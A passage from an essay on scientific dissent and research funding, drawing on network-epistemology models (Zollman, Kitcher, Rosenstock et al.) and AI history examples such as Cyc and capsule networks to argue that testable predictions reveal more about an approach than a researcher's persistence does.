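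Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran this kind of model with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for example because the two methods were nearly equal or there were few scientists and little data. On easier problems, sharing everything worked better. The benefit of temporary diversity is more robust across models, but a real community usually can't tell which settings describe it.

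A later model, *The Mix Matters*, again distinguishes belief from pursuit. It attributes the conflict between compromising with colleagues and making discoveries to how rules for belief combine with rules for inquiry. Cora might do just as much good if she accepted her colleagues' estimate but kept running the trials.

### What funders and forecasters should each conclude

In Kitcher's example, a method with a 5 percent chance of working in principle should still get 25 of 100 workers. With only 25 workers, the chance that it delivers falls to 3.6 percent. Funding the method is right even though it will probably fail, so a funding decision should not count as a sign that the funder thinks an approach will succeed.

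If a funder supports 20 independent approaches with a 5 percent chance each, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will work. If one does, people will probably write about the researcher who never doubted it. The other 19 groups may have had equally determined leaders, and the funder needed to support all 20 because nobody could tell beforehand which would work.

Zollman's model is still useful to forecasters because, if fields sometimes settle too early, rejection is weaker evidence against an approach than it looks, particularly if it followed a few small experiments or one influential study. But this applies to every approach that a field dropped on little evidence, so it doesn't help a forecaster identify which of them was the better method. A field's rejection deserves more trust if the field tested the approach thoroughly first.

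### When a dissenter's testimony is informative

Persistence is weak evidence about an approach because people persist with both good and bad ones. A prediction is more useful if it is unlikely to come true unless the approach is sound. Suppose a dissenter writes down a result expected within three years, which has a 60 percent chance of appearing if the approach is good and a 10 percent chance if it is not. If the result appears, the likelihood ratio of 6 raises a 5 percent chance that the approach is good to 24 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Decades of persistence, with the ratio of 1.2 assumed earlier, raised the same 5 percent chance by less than one percentage point.

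In 2017, Hinton and his colleagues made claims for capsules that didn't hold up well when other researchers tested them. Lenat also made a claim that could be checked when he estimated in 1986 that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017 it had nearly 100 times as many and still hadn't reached its goal. This was much stronger evidence about the approach than his determination to continue.

Naming a bottleneck helps for the same reason. The researchers who asked for massively parallel machines in the early 1980s were making a claim about what neural networks lacked, and that claim was later tested on graphics chips. No new chip or dataset could disprove the claim that "the field isn't ready." A dissenter should also name a result to expect once the missing input is available.

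Denrell and Fang's findings suggest asking for the dissenter's other predictions too, including the ones that failed. If somebody has predicted five breakthroughs and one has arrived, the success should be judged as one in five. Zollman's model suggests asking what would change the dissenter's mind. Cora would have stopped after about 80 disappointing trials, so her colleagues could learn something about the results from seeing her still at work after 100. They could not have learned this from a researcher who would have continued whatever the results were.
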